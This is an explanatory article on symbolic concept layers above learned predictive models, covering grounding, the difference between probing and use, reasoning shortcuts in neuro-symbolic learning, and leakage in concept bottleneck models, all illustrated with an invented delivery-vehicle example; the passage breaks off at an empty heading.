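# Symbolic layers above learned predictive models: what concept labels explain and how they can be wrong

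## What a symbolic layer is and what its labels claim

A learned predictive model is a neural network trained to predict what comes next or what is missing, such as the next frame of a video, the next state of a game, or a hidden word in a sentence. The model represents the current situation as a long list of numbers that people cannot read. A symbolic layer is any component that turns these numbers into named categories or sentences, such as "pedestrian", "door opens" or "intends to cross". Work on such layers draws on symbolic AI, the older tradition of explicit symbols and rules, and on interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks. Much of this work deals with the problem that a name may not match what the numbers under it represent, because people supply the names but the numbers come from training.

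An invented example will serve from here on. A delivery vehicle drives through a town with a camera on its roof, and its model takes in the last few seconds of video and predicts the next few. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) divides a model of this kind into an encoder and a learned dynamics. The encoder h compresses the recent video x into a list of numbers z, the latent representation (in a language model, the usual word is activations). The dynamics f takes z, together with the action a that the vehicle is about to perform, and produces the z of the next moment:

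```
z(t)   = h( x(t) )
z(t+1) = f( z(t), a(t) )
```

If z has a thousand entries, none of them has to stand for anything that people have a word for, because training rewards only good predictions. *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* (2026) points out that predictive accuracy does not ensure that the latent state corresponds to the physical or causal state of the system. The vehicle's model might forecast ordinary traffic quite well from the road layout and some moving patches of colour, with nothing in z that corresponds to a person.

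### Built-in layers and read-out layers

We can write the symbolic layer as a function g from z to a set of names, so that g(z) at one moment might be "pedestrian: yes, door opens: no". Each name is a concept label. The simplest g is a row of small classifiers, one for each name. *Could the Road to Grounded, Neuro-symbolic AI be Paved with Words-as-Classifiers?* (2025) gives the example of a designer who trains a linear classifier on the activations of one layer of an image network to find out whether the network picks up on stripes. A linear classifier for "pedestrian" works the same way. It multiplies each entry of z by a weight, adds up the results and switches the label on when the sum passes a cut-off. A small classifier trained for this purpose is called a probe.

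People want such labels for practical reasons. A passenger can ask why the vehicle slowed down and get "pedestrian, left kerb" for an answer. An engineer who sees that the pedestrian was a shop mannequin can correct the label, and a dispatcher can give an instruction in the same vocabulary ("wait until the door closes"). Explanation requires only that the label be accurate. Correction and instruction require more, since changing the label has to change what the vehicle does, and whether it does so depends on where the layer sits:

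```
built-in:   video → z → concepts → prediction

read-out:   video → z → prediction
                    z → concepts
```

In a built-in layer, the prediction must pass through the concepts, as in the concept bottleneck model, the best-known design. If someone changes "pedestrian" from yes to no, the predictor receives the new value and no other information about the scene. Anything the concepts leave out therefore cannot affect the prediction. A read-out layer is added to a finished model, and the prediction does not pass through it. An engineer can delete it without changing how the vehicle drives. This makes it easy to add to any existing model, but it also means that correcting one of its labels does not change the model.

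Many read-out systems have more than one step. *Probing the Latent World* (Liu, 2026) describes a chain of three steps: a latent model, a layer of discrete symbols and a language interface.

```
z           = E(x)                         (latent model)
s           = the k for which ‖z − e_k‖ is smallest   (discrete symbol)
description = L( s_1, s_2, ..., s_T )      (language)
```

The middle step works like rounding. The system learns a codebook of K reference points, e_1 to e_K, from the data and replaces each z with a symbol, the number of the nearest point. A language model L then turns the sequence of symbols into prose. Liu uses symbols because of what he calls the attribution problem. A language model attached directly to z can write fluent and even correct descriptions from its own knowledge of how the world usually goes, so nobody can tell how much came from z. If it receives only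 the symbols, it has less to work with, though it can still add details of its own.

The discrete step produces symbols without names, so somebody still has to decide, for example, to call symbol 5 "pedestrian". Liu, who built the first two steps on a video model called V-JEPA 2 and left out the language step, states that a symbol such as s = 5 has no intrinsic meaning and that one has to look at which physical conditions consistently produce it.

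### Two old warnings about names

Computer scientists met this problem long before there were video models. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, attacked what he called wishful mnemonics. Ireson-Paine, in a short appreciation also titled *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, describes this as naming things after what you would like the program to do instead of what it does. McDermott's examples were UNDERSTAND and GOAL. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, reprints the passage in which he says that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question", and that the person most likely to be misled is the researcher. McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 instead, then seeing whether one could convince anybody that G0034 implements some part of understanding.

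Almost the same advice applies to concept labels. A researcher can rename the vehicle's label "intends to cross" as G0034 and ask what evidence would persuade a stranger to change the name back. Mitchell accepts that specialists may know such words are shorthand, but she thinks the shorthand still shapes how even experts think about their systems. She makes the same complaint about benchmarks, which researchers name after the skill they hope to test. If a label scores well on a benchmark for "intention recognition", researchers can end up calling the label "intention" because of the benchmark's name.

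McDermott's complaint was about the programmer's choice of words. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how a symbol inside a machine could mean anything without a person to interpret it. He describes a symbol system as a set of tokens that rules combine and recombine purely by their shape. Any interpretation of the tokens as standing for things comes from the people who read them. Harnad compares the machine's position to that of someone who has to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese/Chinese dictionary, where each entry leads only to other entries and never to the things the words stand for. Grounding is the connection between a symbol and the thing it stands for, which such a system lacks.

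He also described how people fail to notice that the link is missing. A program of the time would answer questions about a scene sensibly (who did what, where and why) but turn out to lack the information that a telephone still exists after someone hangs it up and leaves the room. The programmer had projected their own understanding onto the symbols.

Harnad's proposed solution was to build up from the senses. A detector learns the features that reliably distinguish horses from anything one might confuse with them, and the name "horse" attaches to its output. Another detector does the same for stripes. The symbol string "horse & stripes" then defines "zebra", so somebody who has never seen a zebra could recognise one. Harnad thought neural networks were natural candidates for the detectors and would learn the features from examples paired with their names.

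The vehicle's model differs from the dictionary learner because its z depends causally on the street through the camera. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) also notes that Harnad aimed his problem only at symbolic AI. The weak link in a read-out layer is between the name and z, since the model learned to predict without any names and an engineer attached them later. Harnad's test for a grounded symbol is of limited help with that link because it tests behaviour: whether the system can discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. A label that comes on whenever a pedestrian is present does well at identification, regardless of what the model's predictions depend on.

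### Detection, encoding and use

When the vehicle's screen shows "pedestrian", a person might conclude any of three things. The detection claim is that there is a pedestrian in the street. Anyone can check this by comparing the label with the street, without opening the model. The encoding claim is that z contains the information that a pedestrian is there. A researcher can check this by training a probe on z from some scenes and testing it on others. The use claim is that the model's predictions, or the vehicle's actions, depend on that information. To check this, a researcher has to intervene by changing the part of z that carries the information, leaving the rest alone, and seeing whether the output changes as the label implies.

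The detection claim can be true when the encoding and use claims are false. Suppose people in the town nearly always stand at painted crossings, and z records the paint but nothing about people. The label will come on at crossings and score well, so the detection claim holds in that town, but the label would be useless on a country road with no painted crossings.

Now suppose that z does encode the position of every person, and a new probe finds it there. The claim about encoding is then true. The claim about detection is false, because the engineer set the label's cut-off too high and it misses children. The claim about use is also false, because the model predicts the next frame only by extending the motion of each image patch.

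Use without encoding is strictly impossible, because a prediction computed from z cannot depend on information that z lacks. But z can hold the information in a form that the probe cannot read. In that case, editing the pedestrian out of the video changes the forecast, even though the probe finds no pedestrian in the original and a label built on it stays off. Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, therefore takes a failed probe to show only that this particular probe could not read the information, not that the information is absent.

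Encoding without use has been the more common trap, since a successful probe looks so much like proof. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, built a clean demonstration of it. They trained a small network to predict the next state of a swinging pendulum, and then fitted a linear probe for the pendulum's energy. The probe recovered energy from the hidden layer with R² = 1.00, where R² is the share of the variation that the probe accounts for. Next they tested use. The probe's weights define a direction u in the space of activations, and Liao and Cao overwrote the position along u with the value from another state, the donor:

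```
z_new = z + u · ( u·z_donor − u·z )
```

They ran the network forward one step and measured the correlation, τ, between the change in the output and the difference in energy between donor and original. A τ near 1 would mean that the output follows the donor's energy. They found τ = −0.01, and the effect was no larger than that of overwriting a random direction. The network did encode energy, but anyone who labelled that direction "energy" and concluded that the forecast depended on it would have been wrong.

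When Liao and Cao read the same frozen features out to a different target, the pendulum's turning point (which depends on energy), τ rose to +0.97. A claim that a model uses some information should therefore specify the output. The vehicle's pedestrian information could be unused in forecasting the next frame but decisive for a separate braking module. Liao and Cao also acknowledge that their method can underestimate use, because overwriting one direction leaves any duplicate copies of the information intact. A τ near zero is therefore good evidence that the labelled direction is not used, but weaker evidence that the model does not use energy at all.

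The difference between encoding a quantity and using it also matters outside the laboratory. Liao and Cao found that models that all encoded the right quantity at R² = 1.00 still differed in accuracy on unfamiliar data by a factor of up to 7.2. Only the measure of use distinguished the more accurate models from the less accurate ones.

A model can also predict without encoding the quantity in a readable form. When Liao and Cao trained a network to predict the next state of a simulated wave, energy could be recovered from it with an R² of only 0.13, compared with 0.99 for a network trained on a target that required energy.

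*Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a related list of criteria, proposed by the philosopher Harding in 2023, for when a language system represents something: the activations must carry the information, the system must use it for its task, and it must be possible for the system to misrepresent. The paper keeps conditions much like the first two but drops the third because it explains nothing by itself. The possibility of error still seems worth considering for concept labels. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that on the philosopher Fred Dretske's account, carrying information is factive, so a state cannot carry the information that a pedestrian is present if none is. Yet the vehicle's z may well be in its usual pedestrian state when the camera faces a mannequin. The label "pedestrian" then describes the model's state correctly even though no pedestrian is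 there, and an engineer who changes the label to match the street hides the model's mistake.

### Events, intentions and goal conflicts

"Pedestrian" names something visible in a single frame. Many of the labels people most want name things that are less directly visible. Vakalis orders properties by how directly they can be observed. An object's colour is visible in every frame, an instruction shown once is afterwards available only from memory, and friction is never visible but can be inferred from how things move over time.

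An event, such as "door opens", is a stretch of time with a beginning and an end. One z may not be enough to establish it, so g has to take a sequence of them as input. Two careful people watching the same video could disagree by half a second about when the event begins, because one counts from when the handle moves and the other from when a gap appears. Anyone who scores the label therefore needs a rule for where events begin and end. The video is still more or less enough to establish whether the door opened.

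An intention is a disposition toward future action, and it is not visible in any frame. Whether a pedestrian crosses is an unreliable test of intention, because a person who fully intends to cross may step back when a van is coming, and another with no such plan may cross because a friend waves. If engineers train the label "intends to cross" on whether people crossed within the next two seconds, the label forecasts an event but is named after a mental state. Harnad warned about this step in a footnote, saying that behaviour people can interpret as purposeful need not really be purposeful. He made a similar point about rules with a thermostat, which can be described as following the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees" although the rule is written nowhere inside it. The warning applies with more force when the label concerns the model's own intentions, because then there is no person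 to ask what they intended.

The encoding claim is also less certain for intentions. A plan to cross may change very little in the next frame, so training on prediction may do little to make the model store it. Vakalis found an example in an artificial environment. A hidden coefficient could be recovered from the training sequences, but only by accumulating a statistic over a whole episode, which would have reduced the prediction loss by about 0.3%. Probes did not find the coefficient anywhere in the model. When Vakalis added an output that had to predict the coefficient, the same kind of model learned it. Vakalis calls this analysis exploratory, and it covers one environment, but it shows how a fact can be in the data and matter to people without ending up in z.

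A goal conflict is a relation between two goals that cannot both succeed. For example, the delivery vehicle is heading for a parking bay, and a cyclist means to ride straight through it. If the cyclist gives way early, the video shows two road users moving smoothly past each other, because the conflict is about what would have happened if neither had yielded. One system can also have conflicting goals, as when the vehicle has to be on time and keep its distance. Checking the label means checking each goal and then checking that they exclude each other. If two goal labels are each correct nine times in ten and their errors are independent, both are correct about eight times in ten (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81). That figure doesn't include errors in judging whether the goals conflict.

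## Theory: when training fixes the meaning of a concept

The direct way to connect the word "pedestrian" to the vehicle's latent representation is to pay people to mark pedestrians in thousands of video frames. A cheaper way is to write a rule that the vehicle must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. An engineer gives the network two empty slots named "pedestrian" and "red light" and trains it only on whether a human driver stopped. The rule gives right answers if the slots have their intended meanings, so the engineer may hope that training for right answers will produce those meanings.

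*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) reviews the theory of why training often fails to fix the meaning of a concept. A network can answer correctly every time while its slots stand for something other than the intended concepts. This is called a reasoning shortcut.

### One rule, 27 meanings

The engineer's design is a built-in layer with a fixed rule on top:

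```
x (video)  →  c = (pedestrian, red light)  →  y = K(c)
             learned by the network            fixed rule
```

Here c holds the values in the two slots, K is the known rule and y is the answer, "stop" or "go". Training compares only y with what the driver did. Now write c* for what is really in the street. A remapping α is a function that gives, for each true state c*, the values c that the network reports. The intended remapping changes nothing, so that c = c*. But a remapping gives perfect answers whenever

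```
K( α(c*) ) = K( c* )     for every c* that occurs in training
```

Any α that meets this condition and differs from the intended one is a reasoning shortcut.

Two yes/no concepts give four true states: neither, red light only, pedestrian only, and both. A remapping assigns one of these four states as the network's output for each true state, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 remappings. "Neither" is the only state whose answer is "go", so the network must output "neither" for it. The other three all mean "stop", so the network can output any of those three for each of them without changing the answer. That leaves 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 remappings with perfect answers, and 26 of them mislabel at least one state.

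One of the 26 remappings swaps the two names. Another outputs "red light only" whenever there is any reason to stop, so the vehicle stops for a woman on the crossing and displays "red light" as its explanation. The rule computes its answer from this slot, so switching "red light" off changes the answer to "go". The label therefore passes a test of whether the rule uses it, but it fails as a red-light detector because it is on whenever there is a pedestrian or a red light.

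The vehicle's driving doesn't suffer until somebody reuses the concepts. Marconato and colleagues give the example of an ambulance, which is allowed to pass a red light in an emergency. If an engineer moves the trained network into an ambulance, the ambulance will drive on in an emergency when there is a pedestrian in the road, because the network labels the pedestrian as a red light. They also warn about formal verification, where an engineer tries to prove a statement such as "this vehicle always stops for pedestrians". If the definition of "pedestrian" comes from the network, the proof may be about something else.

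More video won't help here. All four states already occur in training and the answers contain no mistakes, so a correct network and a faulty one agree on every example. Adding concepts can make the problem worse, because each group of M concept states that share an answer multiplies the number of remappings with perfect answers by M to the power M. If the vehicle must also stop for cyclists, seven of the eight states require stopping, and the number of these remappings rises from 27 to 7⁷ = 823,543.

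### What changes the count

Marconato and colleagues trace shortcuts to four causes: the rules, the training data, the loss (the quantity that training minimises) and the model class (the set of mappings the network can learn). In the driving example, we can change each of these separately and recount the remappings. The table shows how many values the network may output for each true state, and multiplying the numbers in a column gives the number of remappings left.

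| What is in the street | Rule alone | With emergency task | "Both" missing from training | Single cases labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| red light only | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| pedestrian only | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| both | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Remappings left | 27 | 4 | 36 | 3 |

The engineer changes the rules by adding a second task. A switch on the dashboard signals an emergency, during which the vehicle must stop exactly when there is a pedestrian. The vehicle receives the switch setting directly, so the network doesn't have to learn it. When there is only a red light, the vehicle must now stop normally and go in an emergency, and only the report "red light only" produces both answers. When there is neither a red light nor a pedestrian, it must go in both cases, so the network must report neither. When there is a pedestrian, with or without a red light, the vehicle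 must stop in both cases, so the network must report a pedestrian but may report a red light or not. This leaves 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 ways to match reports to situations that satisfy both tasks.

"Pedestrian" is correct in all four of these remappings. "Red light" can still be wrong, but only when a pedestrian is present, because the light then doesn't affect the answer whether the switch is on or off. The count also assumes that the network assigns concepts to the street in the same way for both switch settings. If the switch were one of its inputs, the network could use one of 27 remappings in normal traffic and one of 16 in emergencies, which gives 432 combinations. A rule with a different answer for each of the four states would leave no shortcuts.

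A state that never occurs in the training data puts no condition on α. If pedestrians and red lights never appear together in the videos, the network may report "both" as any of the four values, and the count rises to 36. In nine of the 36, it reports "both" as "neither", and the vehicle drives on. Marconato and colleagues show that adding examples can rule out wrong readings, using a network that learns to read handwritten digits with only their sums as labels. The examples 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 also fit a network that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 leaves only the correct reading.

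The engineer can change the loss by adding concept labels for scenes with only a pedestrian and scenes with only a red light. Training then penalises the network for getting these labels wrong. This fixes the reports for those two states, but the network can still report "both" in three ways, so 3 remappings remain and 2 of them are wrong. The ambiguity remains even though each concept now has labelled examples with it and without it. A sufficiently flexible network can learn those scenes correctly and still misreport scenes that contain both concepts. In the worst case, people would have to label every combination of concepts, and the number of combinations doubles with each new concept. Combining the labels with the emergency task still leaves 2 remappings, because the network may report "both" as "pedestrian only".

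A loss can also require the network to reconstruct the scene from its concepts. Two different states then can't share a report, but the 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways of permuting the "stop" states remain, including the swap of the two names. Reconstruction would also be difficult in practice, because two yes/no values contain almost no information about what a street looks like.

The model class makes the largest difference in this example. Suppose one detector sees only the part of the image with the person and another sees only the part with the traffic light. Each has four possible behaviours (correct, reversed, always on, always off), so there are 4 × 4 = 16 possible remappings. When there is neither a pedestrian nor a red light, the answer is "go", so both detectors must be off. When there is only a pedestrian, the answer is "stop" and the light detector is still off, so the pedestrian detector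 must be on. By the same argument, the light detector must be on for a red light, which leaves only the intended remapping.

Whether separate detectors succeed depends on the rule. Marconato and colleagues also work through the rule "exactly one of the two is present". An unrestricted network has 16 remappings that give perfect answers, and separate detectors still have 2, because reversing both detectors never changes the answer. Someone must also specify which part of the image each detector receives. In street scenes, this requires hand-drawn boxes or a second network, which makes its own errors.

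### When right answers are enough

Marconato and colleagues restate a 2024 theorem by Yang and colleagues that shows when accuracy on the answers puts no limit on how wrong the concepts are. The theorem measures how much an answer reveals by averaging, over the training answers, the number of concept states that the rule excludes. "Go" excludes three of the four states and "stop" excludes one, so if half of the answers are "go", the average is 2. The maximum is 3, one less than the number of states, and a rule reaches it only if every answer leaves a single state. Below the maximum, if the network can learn any mapping, there is a network with no error on the answers and an unlimited error on the concepts.

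The concept error for a scene has no upper limit because the theorem measures it as −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the true state. If there is only a pedestrian in the street and the network gives that state a probability of 0.001, the error is 6.9. At one in a million it is 13.8, and it keeps growing as p approaches zero. The network still answers "stop" with certainty because it puts the rest of its probability on "red light only". The theorem proves that such a network exists, which is enough to rule out a guarantee, but not that training will find it.

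Guarantees need further conditions because the count of 27 covers only remappings that send each state to one report. A network can also split its probability between reports. For example, it might give "pedestrian only" and "red light only" a probability of one half each whenever there is a pedestrian, and still answer "stop" with certainty. There are infinitely many such mixtures, but a 2025 theorem by Bortolotti and colleagues covers them all. If the count leaves only the intended remapping, then every network that fits the training answers as well as possible has the intended concepts.

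The theorem also assumes that the concepts determine the answer and that each video has one true concept state, which may not hold when a figure is half hidden behind a van. The layer that applies the rule must be less confident when given a mixture of two states with different answers than when given whichever of the two it is more confident about. Layers that sum the probabilities of all the states that fit an answer meet this condition.

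That result assumes unlimited data. For limited data, Marconato and colleagues use a 2023 result by Wang and colleagues, which applies when the input splits into k pieces and the same detector is applied to each, as with the digits in a sum. The result also requires that, when all k pieces have the same value, changing that value always changes the rule's answer. Addition meets this condition because 3 + 3 and 4 + 4 differ, but "exactly one is present" does not, because two yeses and two noes give the same answer.

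If the rule passes, the concept error shrinks roughly as the k-th root of the answer error. For two digits (k = 2), an answer error of 1% limits the digit error to about 10%, up to a constant factor. The number of training examples needed to reach a concept error ε grows roughly as 1/εᵏ, so halving the concept error takes about four times the data for two digits and about a thousand times for ten.

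### The cost of checking

An engineer would like to know before training whether a rule leaves any shortcuts. With n yes/no concepts there are 2ⁿ states and 2ⁿ to the power 2ⁿ remappings, which is 256 for two concepts, about 17 million for three and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for four. A program doesn't have to list the remappings one by one, but *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, April 2026) proves that determining whether a rule leaves shortcuts is hard in the worst case for any algorithm.

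They study a somewhat different setting, in which each of a network's outputs needs a name and explicit constraints limit which names go together. Mostly they require each name to belong to exactly one output. Deciding whether the intended naming is the only valid one is coNP-complete. If it isn't, a second valid naming proves this and can be checked quickly. If it is, no short proof is known in general, and the known methods can take time that grows exponentially with the number of outputs. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, so it is as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. Finding the fewest extra constraints from a given list that together remove every shortcut is NP-hard.

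Swapping every pair of names is a quick test for shortcuts, but it can miss some. Takemura and colleagues prove that a set of constraints free of shortcuts must pass this test, and then give a set that passes but has shortcuts. Three outputs stand for 0, 1 and 2, and each must be one more than the one before, counting round from 2 to 0. No swap of two names satisfies the constraints, but rotating all three names gives (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1), which satisfy them just as well as (0, 1, 2).

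Real tasks can be quick to check even though the problem is hard in the worst case. Takemura and colleagues ran their checker on eight benchmark tasks with up to 21 outputs, stopping at 10,000 shortcuts, and each run took around half a second or less. More worryingly, the checker reached that limit on both driving tasks, even with one name per output. They used only a few artificial examples for these tasks, so a full training set might leave fewer shortcuts. Repairing one of the driving tasks by fixing the names of individual outputs took 21 fixes, as many as there were outputs. For the other, no repair they tried worked within 100 rounds.

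### Latent spaces learned without rules

Many models with read-out layers have no rule K and learn from video alone. For these models, the theoretical question is whether training them to predict guarantees that each entry of z stands for one thing in the world.

The most precise recent answers concern joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), the family that includes V-JEPA 2. A JEPA learns to predict the latent representation of the next view instead of its pixels. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) analyses LeJEPA, a version whose loss pulls together the representations of two related views, such as successive frames. An encoder could do this by giving every frame the same z, so LeJEPA also requires z to follow a standard Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in every direction).

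Suppose that the world has N true variables s, independent of each other and each Gaussian with variance 1, and that every variable changes from one moment to the next in the same way:

```
s' = ρ·s + √(1 − ρ²)·noise          with ρ between 0 and 1
```

If z has N entries too, Klindt and colleagues prove that the encoders with the lowest possible loss are exactly those with

```
z = Q·s          where Q is a rotation or reflection
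```

One can split any function of a Gaussian variable into linear, quadratic, cubic and higher-order parts. Between two successive moments, the linear part has a correlation of ρ, the quadratic part ρ² and the cubic part ρ³. With ρ = 0.9, these are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. Any nonlinear part in the encoder therefore lowers the correlation and raises the loss, so the best encoder is purely linear. A rotation changes neither the distances between points nor the shape of a round Gaussian cloud, so the loss is the same for every rotation and training does not select a particular one.

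Consider what this does to names. Take two independent variables with variance 1, the vehicle's speed and its distance from the kerb, and suppose that training ends at a rotation of 45 degrees:

```
z1 =  0.71·speed + 0.71·distance
z2 = −0.71·speed + 0.71·distance
```

An engineer notices that z1 tends to rise when the vehicle speeds up and names it "speed". But speed and distance to the kerb each contribute 0.5 to z1's variance of 1, so its correlation with speed is 0.71. If the vehicle drives at average speed but two standard deviations further from the kerb than usual, the variable named "speed" is 1.4 standard deviations above average.

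The model still has all the information. Speed equals 0.71·z1 − 0.71·z2 exactly, so a linear probe trained on speed measurements would recover it with R² = 1. Thus z as a whole encodes speed, even though the name on the single axis is wrong. The wrong name also makes the model harder to correct, because if the engineer raises z1 by one unit and leaves z2 alone, the represented speed and distance from the kerb both rise by 0.71. In a larger model the mixing can be much worse. An axis that combines 100 variables in equal parts has a correlation of only 0.1 with each.

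Better performance wouldn't necessarily expose the problem. Klindt and colleagues prove that planning in the rotated space gives the same actions and the same objective value as planning with the true variables, provided that rotation doesn't change the objective. Rotation does change a penalty for high speed, so the engineer would first have to find the direction that represents speed.

Klindt and colleagues prove that, in the class of worlds they consider (independent variables, a stable distribution and noise that adds to each variable), the linear guarantee holds only if the variables are Gaussian. They defend this assumption by arguing that important variables often sum up many small influences. The assumption may be reasonable for a vehicle's position in its lane, but not for a yes-or-no variable such as whether a pedestrian is present, or for the speeds of other cars in a town where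 many are parked.

Including actions in training can remove the rotation. *I Act Therefore I Am* (Liu, Huang and Shi, 2026) studies models that predict the next state from the current state and an action. For example, braking mainly affects how a car's speed changes, while steering mainly affects how its distance from the kerb changes. If each variable's changes depend on the action in a sufficiently distinctive way, a mixture of two variables fits the data less well than the variables themselves.

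For d variables, the proof requires 2d + 1 actions whose effects are different enough in a precise sense. It also requires an invertible link between the true state and the video, and a loss that rewards the model for preserving information. The variables don't have to be Gaussian. Under these conditions, each entry of z depends on a single true variable, although nobody knows in advance which one, and the scale may be stretched or reversed.

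The engineer then names the speed axis by comparing each axis with some speed measurements, finding the one that tracks speed, and working out its scale. Marconato and colleagues reach the same condition by starting from rules. Renaming concepts after training works if the network has only shuffled them or transformed each one separately, but fails if it has merged two of them.

The condition on actions is hard to meet in traffic, because some variables, such as when the light turns red, don't depend on anything the driver does. A variable that no action affects produces a row of zeros in the matrix used in Liu and colleagues' proof. The condition then fails, and the theorem no longer covers any of the model's variables, even those that actions do affect. They report that recovery in their synthetic tests remained good under moderate violations of the conditions, but no theorem covers that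 case. Braking and steering could plausibly help to separate speed from position, but it is much harder to see how they would separate a pedestrian's intention to cross from everything else about the pedestrian.

### From possible shortcuts to learned ones

Most of these results describe training that has reached its optimum, and real training stops before that. For LeJEPA the difference need not be large. Klindt and colleagues bound the average squared distance between z and the nearest rotation of the true variables:

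```
error ≤ D + (ε + D)²          D = δ / ( 2ρ(1 − ρ) )
```

Here δ is how far the loss is above its minimum, and ε is how far z is from having the required variances and correlations. For two variables with ρ = 0.9 and ε = 0, the minimum loss is 0.4. If training ends 5% above that minimum, then δ = 0.02, D = 0.11 and the error is at most 0.12, or about 6% of the total variance of 2. Slightly imperfect training therefore adds little error in this setting, though the rotation is still unknown.

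With rules and yes/no concepts, a small shortfall in accuracy can matter more. Suppose a pedestrian and a red light appear together in one scene out of 200. A network that reports "neither" in those scenes and is right in all others scores 99.5%, which most engineers would accept. The count of 27 includes only networks that answer perfectly, so it leaves this one out. The count of 36, for data in which a pedestrian and a red light never appear together, is closer to the situation of an engineer who accepts that score.

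The counts also don't give probabilities. Training doesn't draw a remapping at random, so having 27 possible remappings doesn't mean the intended one has a 1 in 27 chance. The form of the network, its starting point and the appearance of the objects all make some remappings easier to learn than others. People and traffic lights look very different, which might favour two separate detectors, but a single detector for "something to stop for" would be enough for the task. Marconato and colleagues observe that trained networks often merge concepts this way.

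They note that a possible shortcut need not occur, and that it is difficult to judge how often shortcuts occur in real applications. They cite nine papers in which networks learned shortcuts under ordinary training. Researchers who study shortcuts tend to choose tasks that have them, so these papers show that the problem is real but not how common it is.

One way to test whether a task fixes a concept's meaning, without using concept labels, is to train several networks on the task and compare their concept predictions. If the networks are equally accurate on the task but predict "red light" for different inputs, the task has not fixed what "red light" means. Matching predictions are weaker evidence that the meaning is fixed, since all the networks may have learned the same shortcut.

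## Experiments on models that must predict through named concepts

The counts in the last section show which wrong meanings a network could learn. Researchers test which of these occur in practice by training networks with built-in layers and comparing the concept values with human labels. Most of these experiments use the concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues proposed in 2020.

### How a concept bottleneck model works

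Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, describes the design as two networks in a row:

```
x (image)  →  ĉ = g(x)  (concept scores)  →  ŷ = f(ĉ)  (answer)
```

The encoder g gives every concept a score between 0 and 1, and the predictor f computes the answer from the scores. The predictor learns from examples, whereas in the driving example a person wrote the rule that turned concepts into an answer. People supply the correct concepts and the correct answer for each training image.

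There are three ways to train the two networks. In independent training, g learns to match the human concept labels, and f learns to predict the answer from those same labels. In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns to predict the answer from g's scores. In joint training, both learn at once by minimising a weighted sum of the answer and concept errors.

To correct a concept, a person overwrites its score and f computes the answer again. Suppose the vehicle stops when

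```
4 · pedestrian + 3 · red light − 2  >  0
```

and the scores are 0.2 for "pedestrian" and 0.05 for "red light". The sum is −1.05, so the vehicle drives on. If a passenger sees a child and changes the 0.2 to 1, the sum becomes 2.15 and the vehicle stops.

Corrections help most when the concept is easier to judge than the answer. For example, someone who can't name a bird may still see that its wings are black. Corrections also test the use claim. If f uses the concepts as intended, its answers should get more accurate as more concepts are set to their true values. In the experiments below, the true values come from the data set rather than from a person correcting the concepts.

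### How a score can carry a second fact

A concept score between 0 and 1 can encode more than whether the concept applies. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young".

In a hypothetical set of photographs, half the people are young and half wear a basketball shirt, with no connection between the two. A model must pick out the people wearing the shirts, but its only concept is "young".

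| Person | Score for "young" | Rounded label | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| young, with shirt | 0.9 | yes | shirt |
| young, no shirt | 0.6 | yes | no shirt |
| older, with shirt | 0.4 | no | shirt |
| older, no shirt | 0.1 | no | no shirt |

Every rounded label and every answer is correct, even though age carries no information about shirts. A small network f can learn to predict the shirt from the decimals that rounding removes, which is called leakage.

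Joint training rewards this leak. If both errors are measured as −ln p, as before, and weighted equally, a model that scores exactly 1 or 0 for "young" has no concept error, but it can only guess at the shirt, so its total error is 0.69 per photograph. The leaky model predicts the shirt correctly, and its less confident concept scores add an average error of 0.31, so its total is lower. With scores of 0.99 and 0.95 in place of 0.9 and 0.6 (and 0.01 and 0.05 for older people), the error falls to 0.03, and few people would notice the difference between the scores on a screen. Independent training prevents this particular leak because f learns from exact zeros and ones, so it cannot learn what a score of 0.6 means.

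The leak also makes corrections unreliable. For example, a user looks at a young person without a shirt, sees a score of 0.6 for "young" and correctly raises it to 1. The nearest score f was trained on is 0.9, so f will probably switch from the correct answer to "shirt".

### Two definitions of leakage

Researchers define leakage in two main ways. One compares information. I(C;Y) is the number of bits that the true concept C gives about the answer Y, and I(Ĉ;Y) is the same for the model's score Ĉ. There is leakage if

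```
I(Ĉ;Y) > I(C;Y)
```

In the photographs, the score for "young" gives 1 bit of information about the shirt, while the true value gives 0 bits. Espinosa Zarlenga applies this test to each concept separately and also to pairs, checking whether the score for one concept contains more information about another concept than the true labels do.

The other definition compares accuracy. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the best accuracy possible from the true concepts:

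```
Λ = max( accuracy of the model − best accuracy from true concepts, 0 )
```

For the photographs, Λ is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. This definition is easier to explain, but it misses some leakage. If the best possible accuracy is 80%, and a model gains 5 points from leakage but loses 10 through poor concept detection, it scores 75% and Λ is zero. Adding "shirt" to the list of concepts would also bring Λ to zero, even if the score for "young" still contained information about the shirt.

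The definitions also differ on side-channels, which are unnamed numbers that some designs give f alongside the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga counts a side-channel as a form of leakage, but Kalampalikis and colleagues make an exception for it because it legitimately lets the model predict better than it could from the concepts alone.

### Measurements from 2021 to 2025

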